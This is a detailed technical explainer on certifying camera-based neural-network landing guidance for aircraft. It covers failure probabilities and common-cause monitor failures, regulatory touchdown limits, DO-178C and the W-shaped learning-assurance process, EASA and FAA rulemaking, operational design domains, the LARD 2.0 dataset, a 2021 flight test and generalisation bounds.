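For an autonomous aircraft, the limit on undetected, dangerously wrong guidance is 10⁻⁹ per approach. Without a monitor, the guidance may therefore be dangerously wrong on at most one approach in a billion. With a monitor that misses one error in a thousand, the allowed rate rises to one in a million. For guidance that only advises a pilot, the limit is 10⁻⁵, so with the same monitor the guidance may be dangerously wrong on one approach in a hundred. The network's errors may take up only part of each allowance, because database errors and the other causes in the fault tree also count towards it.

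Moving from autonomy to advice makes the requirement 10,000 times looser. For the risk of catastrophe to stay the same, the pilot would have to miss no more than one in 10,000 of the errors that the monitor missed. For the lightest aeroplanes, where the limits are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the pilot could miss up to one in a hundred. Regulators normally judge instead whether a crew could reasonably notice the problem and deal with it, so nobody has to justify a figure for how often pilots fail to notice.

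### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the probabilities works only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the guidance is wrong than at any other time. Engineers call an event that can cause both failures a common cause. In the FAA's example from instrument flight, losing either a communication radio or a navigation receiver alone is not a hazard, but losing the power supply they share is.

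To put a common cause into the calculation, let β be the fraction of dangerously wrong guidance whose cause also makes the monitor miss it. The probability of unindicated wrong guidance is then

P = p × [β + (1 − β) × m]

For the autonomous aircraft above, p = 10⁻⁶ and m = 10⁻³. If β is zero, P is 10⁻⁹ and the system just meets the limit. If β is 1%, P is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, eleven times the limit. If β is 10%, P is about a hundred times the limit. If every error shares its cause with a monitor failure, P is 10⁻⁶, the same as without a monitor.

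With β at 1%, making the monitor ten times as good reduces P only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from errors that the monitor cannot catch. The designers would do better to remove what the network and the monitor have in common.

In a landing system, the guidance and its monitor can share many sources of error. If both take the runway's width from the same database, an error in that width will affect both. If both use the same image, glare can cause errors in both. In their hazard tables, Balduzzi and colleagues therefore call for an independent monitor for autonomous landing that cross-checks the guidance against data from other sensors.

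Duplicating the network provides less protection than it might seem to, because the copies may make the same errors. Daedalean's uncertainty estimate relies on four networks making dissimilar errors, although they share one architecture. Balduzzi and colleagues cite evidence that different starting weights produce different failures, but say that a complete assessment would have to study the differences carefully.

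Paul and colleagues use three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each with its own network. This protects against a broken or dirty camera, but not against darkness. The network they consider had an average squared error four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions tested, so three copies of it would all become less accurate at night. The flight management system announces a failure when all three outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If the three networks made the same mistake, their outputs would agree and the system would not announce a failure.

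### Limits for automatic landing

Regulators also set limits on where and how an automatic landing ends. These limits cover normal operation as well as failures, because even a system with no faults can land badly in a strong gust. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), part of its specifications for all-weather operations, gives the following acceptable probabilities. In the "average" column, all variables, such as wind and aircraft weight, vary as expected. In the other column, one variable stays at its worst value while the rest vary.

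| Outcome | Average | One variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m beyond the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown more than 823 m beyond the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | Not applicable |
| Touchdown more than 914 m beyond the threshold | Not applicable | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load on the structure above its design limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
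| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, its current guidance for low visibility, has essentially the same average values. It also limits the probability of most of these outcomes to 10⁻⁵ when a satellite landing system has an undetected fault. The applicant must assume that the fault has happened, however rare it is, but may take credit for the chance of detecting it.

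The lengthwise limits of 60 m and 823 m leave 763 m of runway for touchdown. On a three-degree path, being one metre too high moves the touchdown about 19 m further along. If the aircraft aims for the middle and its errors follow a normal distribution, keeping the probability of missing each limit below 10⁻⁶ requires a standard deviation of about 80 m, or about 4 m in height. This rough estimate ignores the flare, and wind and the autopilot use up part of the allowance. A network whose typical errors are well within 4 m could still fail, because meeting the limits depends on its rarest and largest errors, which may not follow a normal distribution.

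Applicants show compliance mainly by simulation, which they check against flight tests, typically about 100 landings. The FAA considers certification flight tests too small a sample to establish probability values. For ILS and satellite guidance, the regulators supply standard models of the signal's errors to use in the simulation. No such model exists for a trained network, whose errors depend on the runway, the light and the weather and persist from one frame to the next. An applicant would have to build one and persuade the regulator that it was realistic.

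In low visibility, a vision system would probably face the same touchdown limits. The FAA wrote its criteria for ILS and satellite guidance, but it allows an applicant to establish the flight path by sensing the runway with a vision system, and it applies the touchdown limits to all types of low-visibility landing system. The limits concern the aircraft's touchdown, so there is little reason to relax them for camera-based guidance.

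Daedalean's documented system would not have to meet these criteria itself, because its guidance stops before the threshold. It is less clear whether a vision system that lands a light aircraft in good weather, or only in an emergency, would have to meet them, because both sets of criteria are for all-weather or low-visibility operations.

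## The development process and the rules for learned components

The design assurance level from the hazard assessment determines what evidence developers must produce about their software. For flight software, that evidence is set out in DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA, which the European body EUROCAE publishes with the same text as ED-12C. The standard has 26 objectives for level D, 62 for level C and 71 for level A. A trained network can meet some of these as easily as any other program, but meeting several of the most important ones gives little evidence that the network works.

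### What DO-178C asks of flight software

Development under DO-178C starts from requirements. For example, a landing computer might have to warn the crew when two sources of height differ by more than 50 feet. Engineers break this requirement down into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Every piece of code must trace to a requirement, and every requirement must trace to code and tests. Reviewers read the requirements, design and code, and check each against the one before.

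The engineers write their tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. Level D requires no coverage measurement. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the tests miss part of the code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has an unintended function, so measuring coverage is a good way to find such functions.

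This approach does not work for a network's weights. Developers can still write a high-level requirement, such as locating the runway's corners to within two pixels, but no low-level requirement specifies that a particular weight must be 0.0137. In Daedalean's Visual Landing System, each copy of the network that measures the runway's outline has about 2.25 million weights, based on figures from Balduzzi and colleagues.

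Coverage fails as well because, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage, even if its input is a photograph of a car park instead of a runway. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, manufacturers that would like to certify such systems, but the standards bodies agree with them on this point. SAE International's 2021 gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, set out to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI.

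DO-178C applies in full to the program that loads and runs the network, because engineers wrote that program. Thorough testing shows that the program uses the right weights and does the arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't show that a network with those weights is good at finding runways.

### The W-shaped process

EASA and Daedalean worked out how to fill these gaps in a joint project that began in 2019. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down the left side, code at the bottom and tests up the right. The project added a second V for the data and training, which makes a W. The project's first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), appeared in March 2020 and used landing guidance as its example. EASA called the W-shaped cycle a "key enabler" for certifying machine learning. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks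 (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to a system that detects other aircraft, and concentrated on explainability and on moving a trained model to flight hardware.

| DO-178C evidence | What remains of it for the weights | What the W-shaped process adds |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability from requirements to code | No weight traces to a requirement | Records linking each model to its data, settings and training run |
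| Review of the code | The design is readable, the weights are not | Review of the data, the training results and the worst errors |
| Tests written from requirements | Still useful, but no set of images can include every case | Statistical tests on images kept out of training |
| Structural coverage | One image runs nearly all the code | Checks that the data cover the intended operating conditions |
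| Timing and memory tests | Unchanged | Repeated accuracy tests on the converted model |

Balduzzi and colleagues then applied the process to the Visual Landing System, in what they describe as an overview rather than a full certification exercise. The trial was not independent, because Daedalean had also helped to design the process.

Development begins with requirements, and the published sample for the network that measures the runway's outline contains three kinds. Some fall under DO-178C and concern the program around the network, which must be able to load a network of up to 50 layers and run it in less than 5 milliseconds. Others shape the network's design, such as by requiring it to output the runway's geometry with an uncertainty. The rest define the conditions in which the network must find a runway: 0.3 to 2 nautical miles away, at angles of 2.5 to 8 degrees, in images within set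 limits of brightness, contrast and sharpness. These conditions determine which images the developers have to collect. None of the sample requirements sets a permitted error, so a network that found every runway but placed its edges ten pixels off could arguably meet them as written.

Data management does much of what traceability does in ordinary software. Daedalean puts every flight recording, batch of labels, data set and trained model into a store where nobody can change or delete it. Software calculates a hash for each item, a short code that changes if the contents change, and records the hashes of the items from which it was made. An engineer can then trace the network in the aircraft back to the flights that supplied its images. This would help an investigator who suspected a bad batch of labels, but it would not explain an individual error, because the records show which images were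 used in training but not what the network learned from each.

Before training starts, the developers choose the types of network to try, the loss to minimise, the measures of success and their target values. Daedalean tracked the median error, the 95th-percentile error and the share of errors smaller than the network's stated uncertainty. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the stated uncertainty is right, that share should be about 68%. The order matters because a team that picks its measures and targets after seeing the results can nearly always find some that its network meets.

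Training is trial and error, as a simplified history of Daedalean's runway detector shows. The first version kept improving on its training images but got worse on the validation images, a separate set used to compare versions, because it was memorising the training images. The team simplified the network and varied the training images more, but the second version did poorly on both sets. The third version, which changed the step size during training, had similar results on both sets but still missed the target. The fourth, with more variation and smaller steps, met it.

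Each time developers compare versions of a model on the validation images, they learn a little about those images, so after enough versions they have in effect trained on them too. The process therefore requires a third set, the test set, which developers do not use until they have chosen a model. They must also provide evidence that no test image was used in training and that the measures and targets stayed the same throughout.

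To verify the trained model, the developers run it on the test set, study its worst errors and examine which parts of the image it relies on. Daedalean could not do this properly because it had no test set. The system was still in its design phase, and collecting a suitable one would have taken considerable time and money. The team instead used the validation images, which it had already used to guide its choices.

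Even so, the step exposed a serious weakness on unfamiliar runways. In example results from 275 rounds of training, the median error in the measurement that locates the threshold was 1.6 pixels on new images of runways used in training and 17.3 pixels on runways the network had never seen. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways. They proposed collecting images of more runways, simplifying the network or varying the training images more.

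### Moving the network onto the aircraft

Daedalean trained its networks on servers with several graphics processors each. A flight computer usually has less power and memory and must produce each result within a fixed time, so engineers often alter the trained model before installing it. They may fuse several operations into one, prune weights that contribute little, or quantise the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely.

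A common form of quantisation replaces 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are then

2 / 255 ≈ 0.0078

apart, and rounding moves a weight by up to 0.0039. Take a unit that adds up 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1. If the rounding errors are random, they typically shift the sum by about

√1000 × 0.0078 / √12 ≈ 0.07

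but if every weight happened to round the same way by the full amount, the shift would be 3.9. Later layers may shrink such an error or enlarge it, and engineers usually have to run the converted network to find out which. Even a small shift matters for landing guidance, because at long range half a pixel can change the calculated distance by hundreds of metres.

New hardware can change a network's output even if the weights stay the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ comes to 0, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸, whereas 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) comes to 1. A graphics processor and a flight computer may add the same thousand products in different orders. The differences are normally far smaller than in this example, but a runway whose confidence score is right at the cut-off could be detected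 on one machine and not on the other.

Certifying the hardware is a separate problem. EASA and Daedalean analysed whether graphics processors in an aircraft could comply with AMC 20-152A and AMC 20-193, EASA's guidance on airborne electronic hardware and multi-core processors. According to EASA's page on *CoDANN II*, the resulting appendix describes several challenges and was confidential until January 2024. Balduzzi and colleagues expected a flight version to run on programmable or custom chips rather than graphics processors.

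Because of these changes, developers have to verify the model again after converting it. They check its accuracy, running time and memory use, and then test it together with the tracker, the filter and the other conventional software. An accuracy test on a training server would not have revealed how slowly the runway detector ran on the 2021 test flights. If conversion reduces accuracy too much, developers can include it in training to adjust the weights to the coarser numbers.

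The last new step is an independent check of the data and the learning. Reviewers confirm that the developers used the test set only as planned, that the data match the requirements, and that any difference between the trained model and the installed one is explained. Ideally, a separate team also builds the test set from the written requirements. If its images differ noticeably from those the developers collected, the requirements are ambiguous. The conventional process then resumes, and engineers test the complete system against its requirements.

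### EASA's levels and proposed rules

EASA classifies AI applications by how they divide work between the system and its user. EASA (2026), a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes four broad levels. Level 0 covers automated collection and analysis of information with no link to a decision. The agency's guidance divides each of the other three levels in two.

| Level | Division of work | Example in landing guidance |
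|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The system gives a person information | Deviations and a runway outline on the pilot's display |
| 1B, assistance | The system supports a decision | A recommendation to go around |
| 2A, cooperation | The system decides or acts within an assigned task, under human oversight | Guidance that steers the autopilot while the pilot monitors it |
| 2B, collaboration | The person and the system pursue a shared goal and can change who does what | A system that works out with the pilot who will fly each part of the approach |
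| 3A, advanced automation | The system decides and acts, and a person can override it | An aircraft that lands itself with a remote supervisor |
| 3B, advanced automation | The system decides and acts, and nobody can override it | An aircraft that lands itself with no supervisor |

EASA used Daedalean's landing system as an example of level 1A in its first guidance, in April 2021. Balduzzi and colleagues placed the autonomous version at levels 2 to 3. Applicants also need a design assurance level, because the AI level does not measure danger. Wrong guidance on a level 1A display can still be a major failure condition.

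These levels come from EASA's concept papers, which are non-binding guidance. EASA is still preparing binding rules under a project called RMT.0742. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Supervised learning means training on examples with known answers, as developers do for landing guidance. The proposal sets general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt these requirements to individual parts of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them.

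EASA (2026) took comments on the third issue of its concept paper from June until 12 August. The draft extends EASA's guidance to level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules). An autonomous landing system at level 3 would therefore fall within EASA's draft guidance but outside its first proposed rules.

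The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law. Its Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the main EU law on aviation safety, so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that section. In practice, the developer of a landing system would have to satisfy EASA rather than go through the Act's own approval procedure.

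An applicant does not have to wait for the rules, because EASA can write special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design that existing rules do not adequately cover. EASA states that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025, but CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later reported that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, thought an AI traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026. Neither EASA's September 2026 paper on its AI work nor AVweb's report from the agency's AI conference that month mentions such an approval. An approval would not necessarily appear in either, so it is still unconfirmed whether EASA has certified the system.

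### The FAA and the joint standard

EASA wrote general guidance first and is now fitting applications to it, whereas the FAA wants to learn from individual applications before it writes general requirements. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles but no requirements that an applicant could comply with. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the FAA will use existing methods wherever they are adequate, start with less critical functions, and at first approve only "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service.

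The FAA deals with individual cases through issue papers, which record an unusual certification question and how the agency and the applicant agree to resolve it. Collins Aerospace used one for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins described the network's design, its operational design domain (ODD), its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing compliance, which is not the same as certifying the product. The requirements were not relaxed for the network even though it was a small part of a larger program. Cofer, who described the case with two co-authors, works for Collins.

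The case is also a limited precedent for landing guidance, because the altitude function is at level D, for which DO-178C requires no structural coverage. Collins and the FAA therefore did not have to find a substitute for this objective, which is one of the least suited to neural networks. Daedalean assessed that guidance advising a pilot on landing needed level C, which does require structural coverage.

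A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is trying to write a standard that both regulators could accept, as they accept DO-178C. The future standard, named both ARP6983 and ED-324, follows the W-shaped process. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, the first issue is limited to supervised learning that takes place before the system enters service, and to level C and below. Human factors and information security are outside its scope. A later issue would cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

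The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025. It aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including worked use cases, are due in mid-2027. After publication, the FAA and EASA would each have to endorse the standard before it became an accepted way to show compliance. EASA's main concern was whether the standard would arrive in time for its rulemaking.

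The level C limit would allow Daedalean's advisory landing system, whose guidance needed level C, but not the autonomous version, which needed level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote a similar limit from EASA, which will at first accept no learned component at level A or B. For the lightest class of aeroplane, however, level C is enough under the FAA's guidance even if a failure would be catastrophic. An autonomous landing system might therefore fit within the limit on a four-seat aeroplane but not on an airliner.

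In conventional systems, engineers can get around such limits by developing one part of a level A function to a lower level, provided that a second, independent part at level A prevents the dangerous failure. A level C network with a conventional level A monitor would follow this pattern. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level merely because the network is one component of a larger system. It is less clear whether the agency would allow it if the applicant showed that the monitor was independent.

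### Process and product

The FAA worries that the joint standard concentrates on how developers build a model and not enough on the model that ends up in the aircraft. A team could follow every step, keep perfect records and still produce a network that misjudges wet runways. The FAA therefore wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of each trained model and show that the installed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

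- precision, or how closely the outputs match the known answers in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the ODD
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in the model's output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the valid inputs

SAE International and EUROCAE answer that their standard already takes a performance-based approach. Engineers set performance requirements for the whole system, and a finished model is either both correct and qualified or neither. The restriction to level C limits the harm if the method proves weaker than its designers expect. The W-shaped process also includes direct tests of the product after training and after conversion for the aircraft.

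Aviation trusts DO-178C partly because of decades of service and partly because reviewers can read the logic that will run on the aircraft. Defenders of the process for learned components can point out that DO-178C does not measure a failure rate either, but learned components have no such service record, and reviewers cannot read a network's logic in the same way. The case for a network's safety therefore has to depend more on measured performance, and the FAA is right to ask for more evidence of it.

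The FAA still needs evidence about the development process, because an error rate means little unless the test images resemble what the camera will see in service and the developers kept them out of training and tuning. Nobody can confirm either condition by inspecting the finished network. The evidence is in the records of how the team chose, separated and used its images. In the landing project, Daedalean had good records of this kind but no test set, so it had no unbiased measurement for the records to support.

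## Operating conditions, data and statistical testing

An error rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. A network that rarely fails to detect a runway on clear mornings may miss many at dusk, so a developer who claims a rate must first state which approaches it covers. Developers do this by defining the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the function is designed to work.

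### Writing down the operating conditions

An ODD for landing guidance consists mostly of limits on the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its orientation. It also sets conditions for the light, the weather and the runway. Bougacha and colleagues chose one set of limits for LARD 2.0, and Balduzzi and colleagues give another for Daedalean's Visual Landing System.

| Condition | LARD 2.0 | Visual Landing System |
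|---|---|---|
| Distance before the threshold | 6,000 m to 280 m | 2 to 0.3 nautical miles (3,700 m to 560 m) |
| Vertical path angle | 1.8° to 5.2° | 2.5° to 8° |
| Lateral angle | Up to 3° either side | Less than 5° either side |
| Pitch | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up | Less than 20° |
| Roll | Up to 30° beyond 4,500 m, 15° from there to 2,500 m, 10° closer in | Less than 30° |
| Yaw relative to the runway | Up to 24° beyond 2,500 m, 18.5° closer in | Less than 30° |
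| Light and weather | "Optimal" weather | Daytime, sun more than 5° above the horizon, visibility at least 4 km |
| Runway | Striped threshold markings, major airport | Hard surface, visible markings, listed in the database |

LARD 2.0 and Daedalean set similar-looking lateral limits, but LARD 2.0 measures the angle from the threshold and Daedalean measures it from a point 2 km beyond. At 0.3 nautical miles, LARD 2.0 allows the aircraft to be 29 m to the side of the centreline, and Daedalean allows about 220 m. An aircraft 220 m to the side at that distance would normally go around. Daedalean had few images from such positions, so its written limits cover more than its data do.

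Some of the conditions, such as "optimal" weather and Daedalean's requirement that the runway be "fairly maintained", are hard to test because they have no numerical limits. Two testers could disagree about whether a cracked runway with faded paint belongs in the test set, and including or excluding it would change the measured error rate.

At airports with several runways, a single image can be inside the ODD for one runway and outside it for the neighbouring one. About 80% of commercial air traffic uses such airports, according to Bougacha and colleagues. They therefore labelled each runway in each image separately, and added an "extended" category for runways that break a limit but stay within twice its value.

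The team used these labels to examine how a detector behaves at the edge of its ODD. They trained one detector only on runways inside the ODD and another on those plus the extended ones. They scored both by average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses runways or draws boxes where there are none. In the more lenient version, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

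On runways inside the ODD, the detector trained only inside the ODD scored 0.967, and the more broadly trained one scored 0.870. The lower score comes largely from the scoring rule, which counted correct detections of extended runways as false alarms. Of the 8,178 extended runways in the test images, the narrowly trained detector still found 4,632, and the other found 7,808. Training a network only inside the ODD evidently doesn't stop it from detecting runways outside the ODD, so another part of the system has to check whether the aircraft is within it.

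Bougacha and colleagues also propose a score that counts only the extended runways that favour the detector, selected after it has run. On this score, the two detectors are almost equal, at 0.965 and 0.969. By definition it cannot be lower than the ordinary score, but it is slightly lower for the detector with the narrower training, so the published calculation is presumably an approximation. The score is convenient for comparing detectors but too lenient to support a safety claim.

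### Building LARD 2.0

Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) released the original *LARD* collection because researchers had few open aerial images. Most of its images are synthetic, but the team also hand-labelled images from real landing footage.

Synthetic images are attractive because they take almost no work to label. The rendering software already has the positions of the camera and the runway, so it can calculate where each runway corner appears in the image. Daedalean's trained annotators needed about 20 seconds to label each real image. The project used more than 200,000 of these images, which works out to about 1,100 hours of labelling.

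For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite imagery, which left 260 airports with about 980 runways. For each runway, the team drew 30 random camera poses, ten in each of three distance bands, and rendered the same poses in five generators. Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps overlay satellite photographs on a terrain model, while X-Plane and Flight Simulator are flight simulators. About 110,000 of the nearly 150,000 possible images passed the quality checks. The rejected images included some taken from inside a hill and some of runways with missing markings or a rippled surface.

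The labels needed more work than the images. The open database of runway corners was typically wrong by a few metres, and the generators place the same runway in slightly different positions. With LARD 2.0's camera settings, a corner that is 3 m too far to one side moves by only 0.4 pixels at 6,000 m but by 9.5 pixels at 280 m. The team therefore calibrated each generator separately:

1. Software placed a virtual camera directly above each runway threshold, looking straight down.
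2. People discarded images in which the runway or its markings were unclear.
3. A neural network, trained on 500 hand-labelled images, located the threshold markings and hence the two nearest corners.
4. Software converted the corners' pixel positions into latitude and longitude.

The labels thus depend partly on another neural network. If that network misplaced a corner, the labels for every image of that runway from the same generator would have the same error. Testing wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the test labels would be wrong in the same way. Bougacha and colleagues describe the calibrated positions as highly accurate but give no figure for the remaining error.

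They assigned about half of the airports to training and half to testing, so no test runway appears in the training data. This is a much harder test than a random split of images. Daedalean selected one of its validation sets at random, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that some images in that set were taken within a fraction of a second of a training image.

The LARD 2.0 dataset covers only major airports with standard markings and good satellite pictures. Developers often justify camera-based landing by pointing to small airports without ground equipment, but a high score on LARD 2.0 is weak evidence of how well a system would perform on a narrow rural runway.

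The team sampled poses evenly across the permitted ranges, which is a good way to find weaknesses near the limits. In service, however, most approaches stay close to the centreline and the normal glide slope, so the average score over these poses does not estimate how often the detector would fail. Balduzzi and colleagues ask for data that both cover the whole ODD and match the distribution of real approaches.

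Daedalean checked how well its own images filled the ODD by dividing the range of each of three position measurements into ten equal parts. This gave 1,000 boxes, and about 700 of them contained at least one image. The empty boxes were mostly positions too dangerous to fly. The result sounds reassuring, but the number of boxes multiplies with every measurement added:

number of boxes = 10ᵐ for m measurements

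Adding pitch, roll and yaw would give a million boxes, more than four times the number of images in the project. A box also counts as covered even if it contains only one image, whatever the weather or scenery. Daedalean's images came from 14 airports, and the team's review found gaps in coverage of desert surroundings, runways wider than 50 m and poor weather.

### From synthetic images to real ones

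A network trained on rendered images may learn features of the rendering, such as unnaturally clean runway edges, and perform worse on real camera images. Researchers call this the synthetic-to-real gap. LARD 2.0's benchmark measures this gap indirectly, by testing detectors trained on images from some generators on images from others.

Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors with the same architecture and settings. They trained five on images from a single generator each, five on images from all but one generator, and one on images from all five. The detector trained on all five generators had the best average score. Those trained without one generator came close, even on images from the missing generator. Leaving out Google Earth Studio slightly improved the result on Flight Simulator images, but in every other case the full training set did at least as well.

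Detectors trained on images from a single generator varied much more in performance. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, which suggests that it had overfitted to how X-Plane renders runways. Detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps did well on each other's images but less well on those from Google Earth Studio and Flight Simulator. Google Earth Studio, which adds three-dimensional buildings to satellite images, was the best single source of training data.

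Training on several generators clearly helps, but it is much less certain that the leave-one-out detectors would also succeed on images from real cameras. The detector trained without Bing Maps still had the very similar ArcGIS images in its training set, so the Bing Maps images were not very different from its training data. Real cameras also introduce glare, motion blur, dirt on the lens and limited exposure, and LARD 2.0 contains only clear-weather scenes.

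The benchmark has no results on real footage, so it does not measure how much accuracy detectors lose between rendered runways and real ones. The original LARD does include real footage, and Bougacha and colleagues mention a detector called YOLO-RWY that improved on earlier ones there, but that improvement does not show the size of the loss for any of them.

Daedalean trained mainly on real images and added about 30,000 synthetic ones. It kept a separate validation set of synthetic images to check how closely they resembled the real ones. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that results on this set do not indicate real-world performance, which Daedalean assessed in the flight test.

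### The flight test of March 2021

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing made two test flights in Florida. A pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew the aircraft while FAA staff watched the guidance on a tablet in the cabin. The midday flight had clear weather with scattered clouds, and the other took off shortly after six in the evening. Balduzzi and colleagues count eighteen approaches, which matches their detailed account if one excludes each flight's final landing back at Melbourne.

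| Flight | Runway | Approaches used in training | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Good guidance, with the runway lost for a few seconds during hard turns |
| Midday | Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Good guidance on two, a failure on the other two |
| Evening | Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Guidance despite severe glare, with distance and height slightly too small |
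| Evening | Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance that started later as the light faded |

On several approaches, the pilot deliberately strained the system by varying the glide slope from three to eight degrees and turning sharply away from the approach path. On the first, undisturbed approach, guidance started about 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS reference.

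The GPS reference was not very precise. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed an uncertainty of 10 m, which corresponds to about 0.12 degrees of vertical deviation at 2 nautical miles and 0.37 degrees at 0.3 nautical miles. Close to the runway, an apparent error of 0.3 degrees could therefore come from either system. The team corrected the GPS heights afterwards using the altitude at touchdown, which should remove a constant error but not one that changed during the approach.

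The two failures at Vero Beach are the most important results of the test, but Balduzzi and colleagues give incompatible accounts of them. In the main text, the system detected several runways, including a parallel one that came into view first, and could not establish a track on the correct one. Its uncertainty was very high and it gave no guidance. In the appendix, on approaches with the same numbers, the system established a track outside the runway and gave erroneous guidance. These are probably the same approaches, because the labels of the two flights seem to be swapped in the appendix.

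The discrepancy matters because the team's hazard assessment rates lost guidance as minor and wrong guidance without a warning as major. In the appendix, the team explains that it had switched off the demonstration system's out-of-distribution detector, which rejects images unlike the training data, because the detector was unfinished. It also states that the later system easily recognises these cases and withholds guidance. The flight test can't confirm this because the detector never ran in flight.

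In the evening, the system failed to detect runways that people could still see. Its camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so the images were darker than the view from the cockpit. On the first approach to Sebastian's runway 23, guidance started at about 1.4 nautical miles. That distance shrank as the light faded but stayed above 1 nautical mile. At the final landing in Melbourne, the system did not detect the runway, although the FAA pilots commented that they could see it. The system was well outside its ODD by then, so the failure did not breach its requirements, but it shows that pilots cannot reliably judge what the camera can detect from what they see out of the window.

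Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. The good results on the evening approaches to Vero Beach suggest that it had learned something general about runways. But both unseen runways were at a single airport in the area where Daedalean had collected training images for the test, and the system failed on two of the four approaches to one of those runways.

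### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network could perform on new inputs than on those used to measure it. Some bounds are based on the network's complexity and training. Traditional bounds of this kind are useless for large networks because they allow errors larger than the maximum possible. Newer ones are better but still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a case in which the bound guaranteed just over 5% accuracy for a network that reached 65% on validation images.

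The other kind of bound ignores how the network works and relies on testing it with many images. If its errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developers test it on n independent images, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|E_out − E_in| ≤ √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

Here E_in is the average error on the test images and E_out is the average error over all images from the same conditions. The function erf⁻¹ comes from the normal distribution, and its value is about 4 in this example. The gap shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many images.

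Balduzzi and colleagues worked through an example for the network that measures the runway's outline. They divided each error by the uncertainty the network had stated for it, so that an error of 1 equals one stated standard deviation. They then assumed a million test images and a σ of no more than 5, and set the chance that any of the resulting limits was wrong at one in ten million. The formula then gives

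√2 × 5 × 4.07 / √1,000,000 ≈ 0.029

For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, the measured average error was 0.284, so the true average should lie between 0.255 and 0.313. A similar calculation puts the standard deviation of these errors between 0.37 and 0.74. The one-in-ten-million figure is the chance that the test images were misleading, not the chance of wrong guidance on an approach, which could be far higher.

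The calculation is for a million test images, which the team did not have. As the team states, it uses averages from the validation images and assumes that a test set of that size would have produced the same ones. The six validation sets had about 2,000 images each, or about 12,000 in total. With that many images, the margin would grow from 0.029 to about 0.26, almost as large as the measured average. The team also left out one runway on which the errors were clearly biased, so the limits don't apply to runways like it.

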